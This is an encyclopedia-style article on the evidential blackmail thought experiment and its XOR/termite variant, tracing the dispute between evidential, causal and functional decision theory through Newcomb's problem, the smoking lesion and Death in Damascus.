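# Evidential blackmail: a decision problem in which evidential decision theory pays for good news

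## Choosing by evidence and choosing by effects

Evidential blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a 2014 technical report that they extended in 2015. An honest forecaster asks an agent for money in a way that makes paying a sign of good news, though not a cause of it. The agent should pay according to evidential decision theory (EDT) but refuse according to causal decision theory (CDT), the two leading accounts of rational choice. The disagreement between them goes back to a puzzle about two boxes that reached philosophers in 1969.

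Both theories use expected utility. An agent chooses among several acts without knowing which of several possible states of the world is the actual one. Each combination of act and state yields an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how good she considers it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea with a student who decides not to study for an exam because he thinks the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying raises the probability of passing. Suppose that passing adds 10 to his utility, studying subtracts 1, and he passes with probability 0.9 if he studies and 0.5 if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and not studying has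 an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

The probabilities in the sum must therefore depend on the act, and the two theories differ over what sort of dependence counts. In the notation of Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, slightly simplified, the rules are to choose the act *a* that maximises:

EDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

The sum runs over the states *s*, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. P(s | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of *s* given that the agent does *a*, which is P(s and a) divided by P(a). The expression do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. To find P(s | do(a)), one sets the act to *a* as if by an outside intervention, revises the probabilities of whatever the act causally affects,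 and leaves all other probabilities as they were. If the act has no influence on *s*, P(s | do(a)) equals P(s).

EDT ranks acts by how good the world probably is, given that the agent performs them. CDT ranks them by what they would cause, holding fixed everything the agent cannot affect. For the student, the two rankings agree because studying helps cause passing. They can disagree when an act is a symptom of some state but does not influence it, just as one toss of a coin of unknown bias is evidence about the next toss without affecting it.

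### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case of disagreement, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. She knows all this, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

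| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If dollars measure utility, then by the EDT formula, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

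The CDT calculation does not use the 99% figure. The contents of the box were settled before the agent chose, so she assigns the same probability *p* to the million being there whichever act she considers. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is.

Both answers are intuitively appealing. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis, a two-boxer, traced the split to two kinds of conditional sentence. One-boxers go by the indicative "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire." Two-boxers go by the counterfactual "If I took only one box, I would be a thousand dollars poorer than if I took both." One-boxers then taunt two-boxers with the question in Lewis's title. Two-boxers reply that they never had a choice about the million, because the predictor reserved the riches for irrational people and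 the opaque box was already empty when they chose.

Lewis wondered whether both camps could at least agree that a good enough predictor can enrich the irrational, but he concluded with regret that they could not, and that "it's a standoff". If a predictor announces that the million will go to whoever makes the choice that EDT condemns, that choice becomes the best available sign of a million. EDT then recommends it, so the description of the case contradicts itself. Evidentialists who know the set-up can therefore never expect the choice they consider irrational to go with riches, and they can consistently keep treating the one-boxers' wealth as proof that one-boxers choose rationally.

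Some causalists narrow the gap by separating the act from the preparation for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person who expects to meet the predictor has a causal reason to become a one-boxer beforehand, since the disposition will lead the predictor to fill the box. CDT can recommend that preparation and still reject one-boxing once the boxes are on the table. The distinction is easier to describe in terms of a policy, a rule fixed in advance for what to do on each observation, such as "take one box if the offer comes". The best policy may prescribe an act that CDT rejects when applied at the moment of choice.

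### The charge of managing the news

Lewis objected to more than EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem. He wrote that decision theory without causation "commends an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters the agent does not control. (He meant "policy" in the everyday sense.) As Gallow explains the objection in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, EDT prefers an act that brings good news even when another act would have left the world in a better state. On this view, the one-boxer gives up $1,000 to get good news.

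The line comes from the first page of *Causal Decision Theory*, which Lewis published in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 1981. He published "Why Ain'cha Rich?" the same year, and later authors sometimes cite the wrong paper as a result. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, credit Lewis with the charge and with the remark that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", but list only "Why Ain'cha Rich?", a four-page paper that contains neither. The ostrich comparison is older than both papers. In his *Letter to David Lewis* of May 1972, Stalnaker considered an act that makes a desirable state more probable without contributing to it, and remarked that "only an ostrich" would count this as a reason to act. Someone who acts for this reason changes the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same.

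EDT does not recommend self-deception. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, that the theory does not support taking a pill that makes one believe all is well. The agent computes P(s | a) from her current beliefs, which imply that people who take the pill are no better off in the respects the pill would make them forget. The news that an agent following EDT values is real evidence, and in Newcomb's problem it is excellent evidence.

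Evidentialists can also argue that someone who wants to know how well she will do if she performs an act should look only at the possibilities in which she performs it, and the probability of a state within those possibilities is P(s | a). Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT is mistaken, but they grant that, when the matter is put this way, it is "far from clear" that the theory is irrational. Under EDT, agents should choose an act at least as desirable as any alternative, where an act's desirability is how good it would be to learn that one performs it. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that causalists must therefore hold that rational people sometimes choose a less desirable act over a more desirable one. EDT also needs no account of what causation is, which appealed to Richard Jeffrey, who gave the theory its classic form in 1965.

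Newcomb's problem is therefore a poor test of Lewis's charge, because it counts against EDT only if one-boxing is wrong, and people have never agreed that it is. Nozick reported, in a passage quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly over what it was. Half a century later, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reported that 31% of 1,071 philosophers favoured one box and 39% favoured two. Among 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes, which is CDT's answer, and 21% favoured one. Lewis conceded that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed with him.

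Isaacs and Levinstein add a second difficulty, which is that other theories reach EDT's answer for reasons unrelated to news. Under Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, agents should do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do at the start of their lives, before anyone made a prediction about them. Such an agent takes one box because that was the best plan. Functional decision theory, which evaluates the output of the agent's decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it, also favours one box. If a person can one-box for reasons like these, then one-boxing alone doesn't show that someone is managing the news, even if EDT recommends it on that basis. A critic of EDT therefore needs a case where its advice is plainly bad and competing theories advise something else.

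### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

For a long time the favourite candidate was the smoking lesion. Suppose that smoking does no harm, and that smoking and cancer are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. An agent who would enjoy smoking must decide whether to smoke. Abstaining cannot remove the lesion, so most people who accept the stipulations conclude that she may as well smoke.

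EDT could disagree with CDT about smoking. Suppose smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100, and the lesion always produces cancer, which nobody gets without it. Suppose also that the probability of having the lesion is 0.8 given that one smokes and 0.2 given that one abstains. EDT then values smoking at 1 − 80 = −79 and abstaining at −20, so it recommends abstaining. CDT uses the same probability of the lesion for both acts, so it values smoking 1 higher than abstaining. Unlike Newcomb's problem, this example has no uncanny predictor, and abstaining in order to have the habits of a healthy person looks much more like hiding from bad news than walking away with a million dollars does.

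Whether EDT gives that advice depends on what the agent knows about herself. Stalnaker described a similar case in his letter, in which a genetic disposition to cancer may go along with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. He specified that the man in the case has no independent way of finding out whether he has the temperament. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT on the grounds that people usually can find out. A lesion that makes people smoke presumably does so by making them want to. The agent can notice this desire, the "tickle", before she acts, and once she does, she already has whatever bad news it carries.

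The tickle screens off the act from the lesion: P(lesion | smoke and tickle) = P(lesion | tickle). Suppose the agent feels the tickle and assigns probability 0.7 to having the lesion. This probability is the same whether she smokes or abstains, so EDT values smoking at 1 − 70 = −69 and abstaining at −70. She therefore smokes, as CDT advises, without reasoning about causes.

Eells meant the argument to apply well beyond cravings. According to *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023), he assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to a symptomatic act only through her beliefs and desires, and that she believes this about herself. A true proposition about her own beliefs and desires, called a "metatickle", then contains all the evidence that the act could supply. In Newcomb's problem, the argument makes EDT recommend taking two boxes. If the predictor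 relied on the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows them, she learns nothing more about the million from her choice. The defence therefore clears EDT of managing the news, but at the loss of the million that one-boxers get, so evidentialists who think one-boxing is correct have little reason to want the defence to apply to Newcomb's problem.

The argument also requires agents to know a good deal about their own minds. Lewis objected that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, and that a theory of rational choice should still provide sound advice for them. Paul Horwich pointed out that an agent may know exactly what she wants and believes and yet be unsure how these attitudes produce her choice, in which case she can still learn something from the choice. Eells replied in 1984 with a version in which the agent keeps revising her probabilities as she deliberates, taking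 account of what she now seems likely to do. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that even this version does not make EDT agree with CDT in every problem, and that where EDT does reach the right answer, it does so for the wrong reason. Huttegger is more sympathetic. Using his own model of deliberation, he finds that the two theories still conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her decisions.

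These objections limit the tickle defence, but they do little to restore the smoking lesion as an argument against EDT. A critic who uses it has to describe an agent who doesn't know her own cravings, and a defender can then blame EDT's bad advice on her ignorance. Soares and Levinstein set the example aside for this reason and because it is open to Eells's defence. They preferred the blackmail case, in which the evidence comes from a forecast of the payment itself. Soares and Fallenstein argued that Eells's defence does not apply to that case.

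## The 2015 problem and why evidential decision theory pays

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* aimed to give a formal account of what makes a decision good, which is a broader question than the dispute between EDT and CDT. Soares and Fallenstein expected highly capable AI systems to make decisions with enormous consequences, and they did not think that testing alone could show such systems to be reliable. They cite an experiment with a genetic algorithm, a program that searches for designs by repeated variation and selection. In a simulation, the algorithm would have produced an oscillating circuit, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Designers who cannot foresee every situation need some general reason to trust the way a system chooses.

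The account they wanted is a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent inside it and picks the agent's best action. Nobody could run such a procedure, but it would define what practical methods should approximate. The hard part is evaluating the actions that the agent does not take. A deterministic program will do exactly one thing, so asking what would happen if it did something else means imagining part of a deterministic world behaving as it never does. EDT and CDT construct that imagined world differently, and the paper presents a blackmail case against each.

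The case against EDT is slightly older than the paper. Fallenstein presented it as joint work with Soares on 10 November 2014, in *Exploiting EDT* (2014). The technical report followed on 16 December, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced it in *New report* (2014) as the second of six reports on its research agenda. Soares and Fallenstein posted the extended version in July 2015, which is why later papers date the problem to 2015. They described that version as an extension of a paper accepted to AGI-2015, a conference on artificial general intelligence. The conference paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, does not discuss EDT or include either blackmail problem.

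### The researcher's message

An AI agent trades on the stock market and has grown rich. Rumours are circulating about the chief executive of a company it has invested in. The agent assigns a probability of 0.4% to a scandal that will force the executive to resign, and it expects to lose $150 million if there is one.

An AI researcher with a reputation for honesty has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly how the agent would respond to a message. The researcher also finds out whether there is a scandal, using information that the agent lacks. Selling this information would not bring in much, as Fallenstein points out, because the scandal is so unlikely. The researcher instead predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message, and sends the message only if one of these conditions holds:

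- (a) there is no scandal, and the agent would pay;
- (b) there is a scandal, and the agent would refuse.

In the message, the researcher explains the whole procedure, says that either (a) or (b) is true but not which one, and asks for the $100 million. The agent has good reason to believe all of this.

An agent is a payer if its policy is to pay when it receives the message, and a refuser if its policy is to refuse. There are then four cases.

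| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Message arrives; agent pays and loses $100 million | No message; agent loses $150 million |
| Refuser | No message; agent loses nothing | Message arrives; agent refuses and loses $150 million |

### Deciding with the message in hand

Suppose the message has arrived. An agent following EDT takes this into account and then conditions on each act in turn. If it pays, condition (a) must be the true one, so there is no scandal. If it refuses, condition (b) must be true, so there is a scandal. In millions of dollars:

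U(pay) = −100

U(refuse) = −150

EDT recommends paying. The scandal's 0.4% probability doesn't affect this advice, which would be the same if the probability were one in a million. EDT would also recommend paying if the researcher had asked for any other sum below $150 million.

For CDT, Soares and Fallenstein draw a causal graph with nodes for the scandal, the researcher's decision to send the message, the agent's payment and the agent's utility. The payment has no influence on the scandal. Let *p* be the probability that the agent assigns to a scandal after reading the message. CDT uses the same *p* for both acts:

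U(pay) = −100 − 150*p*

U(refuse) = −150*p*

Refusing is better by $100 million whatever *p* is. The value of *p* depends on what the agent expects of itself. If it thought itself equally likely to be a payer or a refuser, *p* would still be 0.4% after the message. The agent would learn nothing about the scandal from the message alone, but it could work out from the message and its own act together whether there is a scandal.

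An evidentialist can object that CDT's figure for paying gives weight to a case that cannot occur, in which the message arrives, the agent pays and there is a scandal anyway, for a total loss of $250 million. That would require a mistake by the researcher, who makes none. The causalist answers that the calculation isolates what the payment changes, which is only how much money the agent has. To reject that answer, the evidentialist must hold that what an act reveals matters to the choice even when the act does not cause it. Many people find this plausible in Newcomb's problem because the agents who act on it become rich, but in this problem those agents become poorer.

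### What $100 million buys

Imagine a thousand payers and a thousand refusers, all in the trading agent's position before the researcher has done anything. On average, four agents in each group face a scandal, since neither policy affects the company. The other 996 payers receive the message and hand over $100 million each, while the other 996 refusers hear nothing and lose nothing. The expected loss per agent, in millions of dollars, is:

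Payer: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

Refuser: 0.996 × 0 + 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

The scandal costs both kinds of agent $0.6 million on average. A payer loses another $99.6 million on average, which is the researcher's expected income from that payer. For a demand *c* and a disaster of probability *q*, that income is (1 − *q*)*c*, so the researcher earns more when the disaster is less likely.

After the message arrives, EDT compares only agents who have received it. Among those agents, the payers are better off, losing $100 million each while the refusers lose $150 million. But payers receive the message only when the company is sound, and refusers receive it only when the company is not. The payers were therefore luckier before they decided what to do, and paying did not cause that luck.

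Paying gives the agent only strong evidence that there is no scandal. It does not prevent a scandal, because the researcher has already found out whether there is one. It also does not keep bad news from the agent. If there is a scandal, an agent that would pay gets no message from the researcher, but it still learns of the scandal when the executive resigns and the $150 million is lost.

Soares made a similar point about a later version of the problem in an exchange with an anonymous correspondent, published as MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). He observed that an agent's policy determines which two of the four combinations of message and disaster are possible. A payer gets exactly one of the two, while a refuser gets both or neither. The policy therefore affects when the message comes but not the probability of disaster. The correspondent suggested that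 never paying might be the best strategy at the outset, but that paying was best once the message had come. Soares disagreed with the second part, replying that whatever the agent has learned, by paying "you're basically just burning" the money.

Before the message arrives, EDT advises the agent to avoid receiving it. Abram Demski, commenting on Fallenstein's post, noted that an EDT agent who knew about the scheme in advance would send the researcher's emails straight to the spam folder and block the researcher's calls. On the figures above, a payer that could make itself unreachable would reduce its expected loss from $100.2 million to $0.6 million, so it should be willing to spend up to $99.6 million to do so. Fallenstein agreed, and compared the agent to a CDT agent that is about to face Newcomb's problem and gladly buys a potion that will leave it unable to lift more than one box, so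 that it can't follow CDT's later advice to take both.

### Why self-knowledge does not help

Fallenstein had long been uneasy about using the smoking lesion against EDT, because an AI system would know its own utility function. It would therefore know whether it valued "smoking", and would choose correctly once it took this into account. The blackmail case was meant to work even when the agent knows its own utility function. The trading agent knows how much it wants money, and it still pays if it follows EDT.

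In the smoking lesion, a desire that the agent can notice links the lesion to the act. Nothing comparable connects the scandal with the payment. Before the message arrives they are independent, with scandals equally common among payers and refusers. They become correlated only because the researcher's decision to send the message depends on both. (Suppose a friend tosses two coins out of sight and rings a bell if they match. The coins are independent, but once the bell has rung, a head on one means a head on the other.) For the tickle defence to succeed, there would have to be some feeling or belief *T*, present before the choice, for which

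P(scandal | message, *T*, pay) = P(scandal | message, *T*, refuse).

As long as *T* leaves both acts possible, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

Eells's broader version of the defence, on which the agent knows all the beliefs and desires that lead to its choice, is harder to dismiss. Demski tried to apply it to this case. The agent might recognise that it is the type that pays, and infer that the researcher predicted payment. Refusing would then reveal nothing about the scandal, because the agent would still believe that the researcher had expected it to pay. It would therefore refuse, and the argument for paying would undermine itself. Demski found this implausible. An agent that supposes it will refuse should more naturally suppose that the argument for paying does not persuade it, and that the researcher knew this. This conclusion is unavoidable because the researcher is a perfect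 predictor, and so never expects payment from an agent that will refuse.

The broader defence does expose a problem with the case. The researcher predicts what the agent will do by reading its source code, and nothing in the story prevents the agent from reading it too. An agent that understood its own code well enough would be certain what it was going to do. The alternative would have probability zero, and P(s | a) is undefined when P(a) is zero, so the agent could not calculate the value of the act it was certain not to choose. Demski considered an agent with a "chicken rule", which makes it do something else whenever it can prove what it will do. Such an agent can never prove that it will pay, so both acts remain open to it, and Demski concluded that it would pay.

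Soares and Fallenstein treat the undefined probabilities as a separate fault in EDT. They consider it unsatisfactory to fix this by making the agent slightly uncertain about its own behaviour, because its estimate of an unlikely act's value may then reflect whatever freak event could cause the act. Soares gave an example in the MIRI exchange. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit its brain and reverse its choice, in which case it must also spend $1,000 on a hospital visit. The agent believes that it will take the $100 only if a ray hits it. Under EDT, taking the $100 is therefore worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so the agent takes the $1, which makes its belief true. An agent following CDT would take the $100, which would make the belief false.

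In one respect, EDT has a stronger case in the blackmail problem than in the cosmic ray problem. The belief about the ray is arbitrary, and the agent could refute it by acting differently, whereas the trading agent has good reason to trust the researcher's accuracy. If it refused to pay, it would indeed find that there was a scandal. The objection to paying therefore has to be that even a reliable link between refusing and finding a scandal gives the agent no reason to pay.

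### A threat that payment does remove

Despite its name, evidential blackmail involves no threat. The researcher neither causes the scandal nor offers to stop it. Soares and Fallenstein pair it with counterfactual blackmail, a case against CDT that is closer to ordinary extortion. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, then activates unless the agent has sent $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and will deploy the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

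If the agent finds that the virus is in place, paying costs it $100 million and refusing costs it at least $150 million. CDT recommends paying because paying causes the smaller loss. EDT also recommends paying, because an agent that knows the virus is deployed expects to lose less if it pays. The researcher can foresee this from the agent's source code and so deploys the virus. If the researcher knows that an agent would refuse, that agent never faces the virus and loses nothing.

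In the virus case, a prediction that the agent will refuse removes the danger itself. Refusal gives no such protection in evidential blackmail, where an agent that refuses suffers as many scandals as any other and receives the message whenever a scandal occurs. CDT favours putting an agent that refuses in the virus case, and before the researcher obtains the code, it recommends paying for a chance to make a binding commitment to refuse. Once the virus has appeared, however, it recommends giving in. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should choose the best policy and then act on it, even when another act looks better given what it has since observed.

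Soares and Fallenstein did not think an AI system would necessarily reach this conclusion by itself. In a further variant, "retro blackmail", the researcher already holds a copy of the agent's original code, and the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. A CDT agent sees no benefit in rewriting itself to refuse payment, because its decision now cannot affect what the researcher works out from the old copy. On one way of drawing the causal graph, it would pay as much as $49 million to avoid the change. They took this as a reason not to rely on an intelligent machine to correct a bad decision theory that its designers had given it.

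## The XOR blackmail version and the case for functional decision theory

The case became better known as "XOR blackmail", the name Soares and Levinstein gave it when they moved it from the stock market to a private house and made the demand much smaller. They credited the original to the 2015 paper. In their version, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true. As before, the predictor sends a letter, here asking for $1,000, only if the house has no termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she will not.

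"XOR" is a programmer's abbreviation for "exclusive or", which joins two statements and is true when exactly one of them is. Here the statements are "you will pay" and "you have termites". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, prefers to call the case the termite dilemma, because people don't normally call a demand without a threat blackmail. He also points out that the letter gives a refuser a free and true warning that her house has termites. Payers who know of the scheme learn just as much, since for them the absence of a letter means termites, but they pay $1,000 whenever their house has none.

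Soares and Levinstein set the smoking lesion aside because of the tickle defence and the agent's ignorance of her own desires. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) adds a third reason. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. So the agent must live among people who choose by some other rule, and must not know that they do. In the termite case, the predictor creates the correlation separately for each recipient, whatever other people do.

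### How accurate the predictor has to be

The new amounts also make the problem less dependent on a perfect predictor. In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares said that 99% accuracy would be enough, and that 51% probably would be if the damage were large enough compared with the payment. He gave no calculation, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave the case of a fallible predictor as an exercise. The thresholds below are in neither source but follow from Bayes's theorem.

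Let *s* be the prior probability of the disaster and *a* the probability that the forecast is right, whichever act the agent chooses and whether or not there is a disaster. A refuser then gets the message with probability *a* if there is a disaster and 1 − *a* if there is none. For a payer these two probabilities change places. Hence:

P(disaster | message, refuse) = *sa* / [*sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)]

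P(disaster | message, pay) = *s*(1 − *a*) / [*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*a*]

EDT recommends paying if the first probability exceeds the second by more than the payment divided by the damage. In the stock market story that ratio is 100/150, or about 0.667. With *s* at 0.4%, the predictor must be right about 99.8% of the time.

Accuracy of 99% is far too low for EDT to recommend paying $100 million, because scandals are so rare. Among 100,000 refusers, 400 face a scandal, and 396 of them get the message. But 996 of the 99,600 who face no scandal also get it, so a refuser who gets the message has only a 28% chance of a scandal. EDT would therefore recommend paying at most about $43 million.

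The ratio for the termite letter is only 0.001. With the same prior of 0.4%, accuracy of about 53.1% is enough. At that accuracy, the probability of termites is 0.453% given refusal and 0.353% given payment, a difference worth $1,000 under EDT. Soares's figure of 51% is also right for these dollar amounts if the prior is at least about 1.3%.

An evidentialist therefore cannot dismiss the termite case as a puzzle about infallible beings. The small payment also makes the critics' case harder to argue, because $1,000 looks like cheap insurance against a $1,000,000 loss. Soares and Levinstein admit that some readers may be tempted to pay, but hope the temptation will fade once those readers see how functional decision theory handles the letter.

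### Choosing the output of a procedure

That theory is functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent regards her choice as the output of a mathematical function of her beliefs, preferences and observations. Other things in the world can depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they will both show 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and they hold that an accurate predictor's forecast depends in this way on the agent's decision.

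In the notation used above for EDT and CDT, the rule is to choose the act *a* that maximises:

FDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

FDT(P, G) is the output of the agent's procedure, given her probabilities P and a graph G that shows logical as well as causal dependence. Soares and Levinstein's slogan for FDT is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." CDT imagines an intervention that sets the act, whereas FDT imagines one that sets the procedure's output and revises everything that depends on it.

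In Newcomb's problem, setting the output of the agent's decision procedure to "one box" changes both the forecast and the act, so FDT gives the two acts the same values as EDT and recommends one box. It does so only because the forecast depends on that procedure. Suppose instead that the predictor looks only at eye colour, and that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed agent who knows this knows that her procedure does not affect the forecast, so FDT recommends that she take both boxes.

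Soares and Levinstein added the eye-colour example when they revised the paper for *The Journal of Philosophy*, where it appeared in May 2020 with Levinstein as first author. They also loosened their account of prediction. In the conference text, good predictors use the same procedure as the agent or a similar one. In the revised version, even an appointment book can serve as a predictor if its contents depend on how the agent decides.

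Functional decision theory is incomplete, as its inventors acknowledge. It asks what would follow if a function had a different output, but a function has only one output for a given input, so this is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Nobody has a full theory of how to answer such questions, or of when two procedures are similar enough that their outputs vary together. Soares and Levinstein reply that the dependencies are clear in the problems they discuss.

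Soares and Levinstein's main objection to CDT comes from the case that gave their paper its title. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already correctly predicted whether she will stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting in the city he predicted. Under both EDT and FDT, she stays and saves the dollar. Under CDT, Death's location is fixed, so fleeing looks better the more she expects to stay, and staying looks better the more she expects to flee. On the refinement of CDT they discuss, she ends up almost evenly divided between the two, so she sometimes pays the dollar to flee and still dies.

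| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | Unstable | Stay |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

Without the last row, FDT could be mistaken for EDT with a more elaborate justification. Soares and Levinstein therefore return to the termite letter to show that FDT's recommendations differ from EDT's as well as CDT's.

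### Why FDT refuses

The output of the agent's procedure affects whether the letter comes, because the predictor forecasts that output. It doesn't affect the termites. The conference paper makes the argument in words, and the journal version sets it out as a sum over four states of the world, with and without the letter and with and without termites. The payoffs depend only on the termites and the payment:

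| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse | −$1,000,000 | $0 |

If *t* is the probability of termites, the two values are:

U(pay) = −1,001,000*t* − 1,000(1 − *t*)

U(refuse) = −1,000,000*t*

Refusing is better by $1,000 whatever *t* is, so refusing dominates paying. But this calculation slightly overstates the cost of paying, because it subtracts $1,000 even when the payer has termites. With a perfect predictor, a payer who has termites never gets a letter. Soares corrects this in the MIRI exchange, where the paying policy costs $1,000,000 if there are termites and $1,000 if there are none. Refusing is then better by 1,000(1 − *t*) dollars, which is $996 when *t* is 0.4%.

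The dominance argument will not persuade anyone who starts from EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this when discussing Newcomb's problem, where they point out that every expected utility theory has its own notion of dominance. The claim that paying makes things worse "whether or not there are termites" holds the termites fixed while varying the act, which an evidentialist refuses to do. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare how well agents do.

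FDT, however, avoids an impossible case that evidentialists object to in CDT's reasoning. In that case, the letter comes, the agent pays and there are termites anyway. Suppose an agent who follows FDT gets the letter, refuses to pay and finds termites. She would say that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, and she would still have had termites.

That answer leaves unclear why an agent who is holding the letter should consider a world in which it never came. Soares's reply builds on his observation that her policy settles which combinations of letter and termites are possible. To find out what she would do, the predictor must imagine her reading the letter in a house without termites. If she would refuse to pay there, the imagined scene contradicts the letter, so the honest predictor cannot send it to such a house. Soares advises her to reason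 as if she did not yet know whether her own situation was one of these contradictory scenes. He writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked," meaning that she will never prove the predictor wrong, but her readiness to refuse prevents the letter from being sent when there are no termites.

Many people will object to setting aside something they can see in front of them. Soares's correspondent objected that someone who cares about her own future should do what is best given what she has learned. The dispute doesn't change the advice in the termite case, because CDT recommends refusing to pay even though it takes the letter's arrival as given.

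It matters much more in the virus case, which Yudkowsky and Soares retell as "mechanical blackmail", with $1,000 demanded to stop a leak costing $1,000,000. FDT refuses even after receiving the demand, because refusers seldom receive one. If the blackmailer mistook refusers for payers more than once in 1,000 times, a refuser would expect to lose more than $1,000, and FDT would recommend paying. In XOR blackmail, no error rate could make FDT recommend paying, because neither policy changes the probability of termites. The termite letter is therefore an easy case for FDT. It counts against EDT if refusing is right, but it gives no reason to prefer FDT to CDT.

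### Is the predictor picking on EDT?

Any theory loses to an opponent who sets out to punish it. The essay *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* uses this point against FDT, with a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. FDT's followers miss out, but that isn't evidence about whether FDT is a correct account of rationality. A defender of EDT can try the same reply here by describing the letter as an attack on people who reason evidentially.

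Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such demons prove nothing. They restrict their claims to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem itself. The termite problem is fair in this sense. An EDT follower who refused, for whatever reason, would keep her $1,000, and a CDT follower who panicked and paid would lose it. The predictor may well have designed the letter for evidentialists, but it treats all payers alike.

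The definition of fairness does not exclude every unfair game. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one that punishes anyone who acts in the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent. The outcome depends only on the act, yet that agent cannot win. They have no general way to exclude such games. But the charge of unfairness fails against XOR blackmail, because its rule depends only on payment and termites and is the same whoever receives the letter.

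Judged before any letters go out, refusers lose less on average, but among those who hold a letter from a perfect predictor, payers lose less. The lower average therefore does not show that refusers "do better" in a sense that an evidentialist must accept. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, lists XOR blackmail among the problems that have kept the field divided, and complains that authors often declare one theory better than another without saying what performing well means. One of Sjölander's examples is Soares and Levinstein's statement that EDT gets Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus right.

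Sjölander proposes scoring a theory by what would happen if an outside intervention, such as education, made a whole population follow it. Sjölander applies the idea to the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem. If we apply it to the termite letter, with a perfect predictor and a 0.4% prior chance of termites, it favours refusing to pay, because a population of payers would lose an average of $996 more per person than a population of refusers and have just as many infested houses. But an evidentialist can object to the measure, since scoring whole populations already favours judging policies in advance over judging acts by the evidence at hand.

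### The evidentialist's wager

The case also comes up in a debate about what to do when one is unsure which decision theory is correct. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist should often act on EDT even if she thinks CDT considerably more likely to be right. They say she should hedge by following the theory under which the stakes are much higher. If many agents elsewhere decide as she does, her act is evidence about all of their acts, which raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT.

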